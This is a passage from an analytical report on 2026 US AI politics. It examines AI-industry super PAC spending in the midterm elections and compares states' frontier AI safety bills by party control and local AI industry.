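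In some states the networks' choices were the reverse of what one would expect from the candidates' parties. In Utah, Leading the Future spent $1.1 million on Ben McAdams, a Democrat, while Public First spent $1 million on Celeste Maloy, a Republican. In Florida's 25th District, Public First supported the Republican Scott Singer and Leading the Future supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer in November. Both networks backed Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* counted him among Leading the Future's choices, and Public First's Republican arm spent $808,341 on him.

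Leading the Future also backed Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who, with his coauthors, released the Great American AI Act draft two days after his primary. The network therefore opposed Bores, who wrote a state frontier law, and supported Obernolte, who co-wrote a similar federal bill that would have overridden it. The two belong to different parties, but the network also supported 16 Democrats, so its stated goal of a single national law explains the choice better than party does.

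### Whether the money gave the issue a party label

Voters could learn little about AI from these ads, although campaign ads can teach them what each party stands for. One ad from Public First's side quoted President Trump's praise for Maloy, and one from Leading the Future's side said that Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, had stood up to drug companies. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) found the text of the ads so generic that AI might have written it. A Utah Republican who saw the Maloy ad would have learned that Trump liked her, but not that the ad's funders wanted stricter rules for AI companies.

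The donors' identities did more to create a party label. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections and the Brockmans gave $50 million, mostly to Republicans in both cases. Democrats used this against Leading the Future. In April Tech Oversight (2026) called on several Democrats in Congress to disavow the network's endorsement because Trump's biggest backers in the technology industry funded the network. In his concession speech, Bores called its donors oligarchs "who are fueling Donald Trump". Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among its funders, said in October that he would not donate again.

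These attacks presented the money against frontier bills as Republican, rather than the bills themselves as Democratic, but the effect could be similar in time. A Democrat who hears that Trump's donors oppose AI regulation has a reason to support it unrelated to catastrophic risk. After the midterms, Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who leads the progressive caucus in the House, said that Democrats must protect Americans from "AI billionaires".

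Democrats accepted the network's help despite the label. The New Republic reported that Think Big had intervened in 15 Democratic primaries by September. It supported Yvette Clarke of New York and endorsed Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI.

Republicans who accepted the money did not always adopt the donors' views either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governor's race and then supported state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed. Maloy, whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

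The money mostly divided each party internally over who should regulate AI and how strictly. The division is not simply between OpenAI and Anthropic, although Jack Schlossberg, another candidate in the New York primary, told Bores that he was in the middle of a "civil war" between them. OpenAI's own employees helped persuade Brockman not to give more to Leading the Future. They had also donated more than $300,000 to campaigns by the end of March, and many of the largest donors appeared to work on AI safety. Carson says that Public First Action has received money from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

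### Endorsements and local issues

Endorsements and local issues could explain all three results without AI. In New York, Lasher had the support of Jerry Nadler, the popular retiring congressman, and of Governor Hochul, for whom he had been policy director. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent at least $10 million to help him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) also describes the race as a contest over the Kennedy name, health policy and how to oppose Trump.

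San Francisco's voters had just as many other issues to consider. Wiener and Chan differed on arms sales to Israel, and The Intercept (2026) reported that Wiener opposed two wealth taxes on the ballot. Many of his supporters cited his effectiveness as a legislator and his more than 100 laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*. He also had the state Democratic Party's endorsement, which helps explain how he won without Pelosi's.

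This objection is right about what caused the results. A four-point loss to a candidate with Lasher's advantages doesn't show that the RAISE Act hurt Bores or that the ads defeated him. Wiener's victory doesn't show that San Franciscans were voting for SB 53 either, so neither network can cite these races as proof that its message was popular.

The objection is weaker against a more modest conclusion, that writing a frontier bill did not ruin a candidate's chances in either party. Two of the three bill authors won, and the third came close against a well-funded opponent who agreed with him about the bill. Local issues can make up for a small disadvantage, but they are unlikely to have made up for a severe one in all three races.

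The networks' overall records are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI regulation. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided when NDTV Profit counted, and Public First's won 10 of 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. McAdams, one of the Democrats it helped most, said after the election that AI could cure cancer, "but it could also destroy our kids", and called for federal guardrails.

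## Party control or home industry: comparing the states

Comparing states is the most direct way to separate the effect of party control from the effect of having AI companies nearby. This is hard because few states have considered a frontier AI safety bill, and the ones that enacted one are alike in several other ways.

### Which bills count

The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, labels a bill "F" if it has provisions that apply only to frontier models or similar general-purpose systems. On 3 March 2026, eleven states had a bill or law with that label.

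The code shows which models a bill covers but not what their developers must do. A stricter rule counts a bill only if it also requires frontier developers to have a safety plan against catastrophic harm. Eight states clearly have a bill that meets this rule.

The other three are borderline. Connecticut enacted SB 5. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, a review by the start-up lobby group Engine, describes the law as regulating frontier developers, but Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports that Connecticut kept only whistleblower protections for the developers' employees. Vermont's H 341 combines frontier rules with rules on automated decisions. The tracker records only one kind of duty in Virginia's HB 713. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan list neither state among those following California and New York on catastrophic risk.

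The list may still be incomplete. The tracker mostly covers laws and active bills, so it leaves out bills that died in 2024 or 2025, such as SB 1047. It also leaves out bills filed after early March. Louisiana's SB 474, whose contents are unclear, is also missing.

| State | Party control | Leading developer present | Lead sponsor | Furthest stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Democratic | Headquarters of most | Democrat | Signed | Law (SB 53), after the veto of SB 1047 |
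| New York | Democratic | Large offices | Democrat | Signed | Law, after the governor's changes |
| Illinois | Democratic | No | Democrat | Signed | Law |
| Massachusetts | Democratic | No | Democrat | Passed the Senate | In conference committee in November 2026 |
| Michigan | Divided | No | Republican | House committee | Stalled |
| Nebraska | Republican | No | Republican | Committee, on replacement text | Postponed indefinitely |
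| Tennessee | Republican | xAI data center | Republican | Passed the House, on amended text | Died in the Senate |
| Utah | Republican | No | Republican | House committee | Died in the House |

Party control is as it stood during each session, before the November 2026 elections. Nebraska counts as Republican because Republicans hold the governorship and most seats in its officially nonpartisan legislature.

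In all eight states, the lead sponsor belonged to the party that controlled the sponsor's chamber, so the table can't show whether a bill's fate depends on its sponsor's party or on the party in charge.

### Four groups of states

During the 2026 sessions, Democrats held 16 trifectas and Republicans held 23. The other 11 states had divided governments.

Deciding which states have a home industry is harder. California clearly has one. New York has large offices of several developers, and Washington is home to Microsoft and Amazon, which build their own models and supply computing power to other developers.

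Texas and Tennessee count as states with an AI industry only on a generous definition, because of the very large data centers that OpenAI uses in Abilene and xAI uses in Memphis. Without these two states, the comparison would include no Republican states with an AI industry. This section does not count other states' data centers, because companies have built them in much of the country and a finished one employs few people.

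| Group | States | Introduced a frontier bill | Enacted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic, with industry | 3 (California, New York, Washington) | 2 | 2 |
| Democratic, without industry | 13 | 2 (Illinois, Massachusetts) | 1 |
| Republican, with industry | 2 (Texas, Tennessee) | 1 | 0 |
| Republican, without industry | 21 | 2 (Nebraska, Utah) | 0 |

Michigan, the only divided state on the list, introduced a bill but did not enact it.

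Having a home industry predicts whether a state's legislators introduced a bill better than party control does. Legislators introduced one in three of the five states with a home industry (60 percent) and four of the 34 without one (12 percent). The gap between the parties was smaller, with bills introduced in 25 percent of Democratic trifectas and 13 percent of Republican ones. Counting the borderline bills in Connecticut and Virginia would raise the Democratic figure to 38 percent.

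Party is the better predictor of what happened next. Three of the four Democratic states on the list enacted a frontier law, and none of the other four did. If chance had picked three of the eight states to enact laws, the probability that all three would be Democratic is:

(4 ÷ 8) × (3 ÷ 7) × (2 ÷ 6) = 1 in 14

The pattern for party control is suggestive, but chance could produce it. Home industry does worse on the same test. Two of the three laws came from the three listed states with a home industry (California, New York and Tennessee), and chance would produce a match at least that good about 29 percent of the time.

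Even these odds overstate the evidence for the party explanation, because they treat each state's decision as independent. New York and Illinois copied much of California's law, so the three laws count as fewer than three independent decisions. Eight states and three related laws are too few to estimate how much party control raises the chance of enactment. The cases are more useful for testing absolute claims, which a single exception can disprove.

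### Illinois and Massachusetts

Illinois passed a frontier law without having a frontier AI lab based there, so a state does not need a home lab to pass one. The law's audit requirement is also consistent with the idea that politicians regulate a local industry less strictly.

Massachusetts may become a second example. Senator Barry Finegold, a Democrat, sponsored its original frontier bill, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*. A later version, S 2630, reproduced California's text. In July 2026 the Senate passed much stricter rules as part of an economic development bill. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that the rules would have outside organizations evaluate the catastrophic risks of leading models at least every 120 days and would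 make the findings public. The state could not use the findings to halt development.

OpenAI warned that these reviews would slow the release of models that help defend against cyberattacks, while Anthropic praised the proposal. Finegold said in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) that the state could keep people safe and still be "a globally competitive powerhouse".

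Massachusetts's economic development bill was still in a conference committee in mid-November, with a deadline of 5 January 2027, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026). Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the bill as having passed both chambers, but Ryan reported in August that the House and Governor Maura Healey, a Democrat who had left the AI rules out of her own proposal, had yet to agree to them. If the state enacts the rules, the two strictest frontier laws will come from Democratic states without a leading lab. If Healey or the House removes them, the wish to attract AI companies may have had the same effect as the wish to keep them.

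### Utah and Tennessee

Utah fits both versions of the location argument poorly. It has no leading lab to supply expertise or to protect, yet one of its legislators, Doug Fiefia, introduced a frontier bill and the state's leaders set it aside. Legislators can get expertise without a lab in their state. Fiefia is a former Google executive, according to PYMNTS, and Future Caucus describes him as part of a loose network of former technology workers in state legislatures.

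Some evidence weighs against the explanation that Tennessee's frontier bill failed because legislators wanted to protect xAI, which has a data center in the state. The bill's sponsor attributed the narrowing of its text to the White House. Tennessee also enacted SB 1493, which Engine says makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support. Engine campaigns against such rules and may describe them in the harshest terms, but a legislature intent on shielding AI developers would be unlikely to impose criminal penalties for how they train models.

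### Texas and Washington

Texas enacted a broad AI law in 2025, but not a frontier law. According to Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress*, Giovanni Capriglione's first version would have regulated high-risk uses, somewhat as the European Union does, but he rewrote it to focus on government agencies. He later told Bloomberg Government that he was not particularly worried about the White House's review of state laws because his law was "well within the intent" of the administration's framework.

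Texas has had little opportunity to consider a frontier bill. Its legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and the last one ended in June 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier law. SpaceX, which is based in Texas, has since bought xAI. The session that begins in January 2027 will therefore be the first in which a Republican-led legislature could regulate a frontier developer owned by a company in its own state.

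Washington is the hardest state to explain by party control. It has a Democratic trifecta, and in 2026 its legislators enacted laws on companion chatbots and on AI decisions by health insurers. The IAPP tracker lists five Washington proposals, some with versions in both chambers, but none has frontier provisions. Legislators may have wanted to protect Microsoft and Amazon, which are based in the state, but Washington's inaction needs no special explanation, because 12 of the 16 Democratic trifectas had no qualifying frontier bill and most of those 12 have no comparable industry.

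### Introduction, floor support and enactment

One legislator who likes an idea can introduce a bill, but enactment depends on party leaders and a governor, so introduction and enactment can easily have different causes.

Where Republicans introduced bills depended partly on where advocates chose to work. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reports that the Secure AI Project and Encode AI registered lobbyists in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah before Republicans filed their bills. The two groups spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March. Encode also gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign days before he introduced his bill. TechBuzz News (2026) says the Secure AI Project "helped shape" the bill's text.

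The Examiner presents this as left-wing influence on Republican states. The Secure AI Project replied that it supports legislators of both parties and that many of them approach the group first. Either way, the number of Republican states with a frontier bill depends partly on the advocates' budgets.

According to Brennen, 32 percent of all state AI laws enacted in 2025 and 31 percent of those enacted in the first half of 2026 had sponsors from both parties.

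Floor support cannot be compared between Democratic and Republican states because no Republican-led chamber has voted on a bill text that clearly contained frontier AI safety requirements. Among the three states with frontier AI safety laws, Republican support in the lower chambers was lowest in California, where the industry is strongest, and highest in Illinois.

The timing of the votes doesn't explain that order, since California's vote on SB 53 came after New York's and before Illinois's. Republicans in California may have been protecting a local industry, but the leading developers' support for the Illinois bill could explain the order just as well.

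Enactment is where the parties differ most, and the difference is specific to frontier bills. Brennen found that by 1 July 2026, 69 percent of Democratic trifectas and 61 percent of Republican ones had enacted some AI law that year. Laws on companion chatbots and similar products were about equally common:

| Type of law | Democratic trifectas | Republican trifectas |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots or similar, enacted in the first half of 2026 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
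| Frontier models, enacted in 2025 or 2026 | 3 of 16 (19%) | 0 of 23 |

Republican legislatures are therefore willing to regulate AI companies, which counts against a simple version of the ideology explanation. A narrower version could still be true, in which Republicans accept rules for products that reach children but not rules for developing a model.

### Softer bills and borrowed texts

Frontier bills became milder after 2024. CSIS found that no newer bill it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The milder terms might explain why later bills passed, but they don't explain why results differed between Democratic and Republican states. Utah's bill was about as mild as SB 53 and failed, while the stricter Illinois bill passed.

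Model texts from national advocates are also unlikely to be the cause. Illinois had its own bill, SB 3261, which combined catastrophic risk with child protection like the bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, and according to Steptoe it failed too. Such bills therefore failed in all four states, whichever party controlled them, which might suggest that the design was at fault.

But Illinois legislators had several frontier bills to choose from, and they passed SB 315 while letting SB 3261 and at least two others die in the same session. Legislators in the Republican states had no second frontier bill to consider. Borrowed texts can explain why similar bills appeared in several states at once, but not why only Democratic states enacted one.

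Groups other than advocates of frontier bills also supply legislators with bill text. The Cato Institute's *States remain AI regulatory leader* notes that ALEC, the conservative network of state legislators, has model legislation on AI.

### Staff and size of the state

California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts have full-time legislatures with large professional staffs, while Utah's regular session lasts 45 days. Staff matter for technical bills. A legislative researcher in Virginia said the office that drafts the state's bills has "limited technology law expertise" (Radio IQ, *Delegate*, 2026).

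A shortage of staff is a weak explanation for why the Republican bills failed, though, because advocates had helped write them and committees had already approved them. Michigan's bill stalled even though the state has a full-time legislature. A shortage of staff is more likely to discourage legislators in small states from introducing a bill at all.

State size is harder to rule out as an explanation. Legislators told WTOP News that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 20 percent of the national population and 40 percent of the US AI market. Companies can't easily ignore rules in those states, so legislators there have more reason to pass them. Utah and Nebraska have far less influence over companies. Texas and Florida, the two largest Republican states, would be a fairer comparison, but neither appears in IAPP's list of states with frontier provisions.

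### Federal pressure

Federal pressure is the most serious of these problems, because all three bills in Republican trifectas date from 2026, after Trump's executive order of December 2025. No Republican trifecta has therefore considered a frontier bill without White House opposition. California had enacted its law before the order, and New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act. Michigan's bill also stalled before the order, but the state had a divided government.

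The pressure also affected Democrats. Radio IQ reported that Cliff Hayes, a Democrat who chairs Virginia's joint technology committee, said the order had stopped the state from regulating AI in 2026. He now promises rules in 2027 on subjects such as chatbots and children's safety. Illinois Democrats passed a frontier law despite the order, so party control did not determine how a state responded.

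Brennen's figures leave the overall effect unclear. By 1 July, 29 states had enacted AI laws in 2026, down from 39 at the same point in 2025, but the number of laws fell only from 121 to 109. States that had enacted no AI law had more broadband funding at stake on average, $921 million compared with $742 million, as would be expected if the threat to withhold it were decisive. But Brennen calculated that a single new law in California would reverse that difference. His count covers all AI laws, including those on child safety that the order exempted, so it could hide a stronger effect on frontier bills.

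Even if White House pressure did stop the Republican bills, party would still be a cause, because that pressure would be a way for the national party to affect the states. But it would mean that Republican legislators might have passed the bills if left alone, rather than refusing because of their own ideology.

The 2027 sessions will provide more cases. Democrats won full control of six more states in November, according to Lau and colleagues, and some of those states may take up frontier bills for the first time. But more cases from Democratic states will not show what Republican legislatures would do on their own. Learning that would require a Republican-led state to consider a frontier bill that the White House did not oppose.
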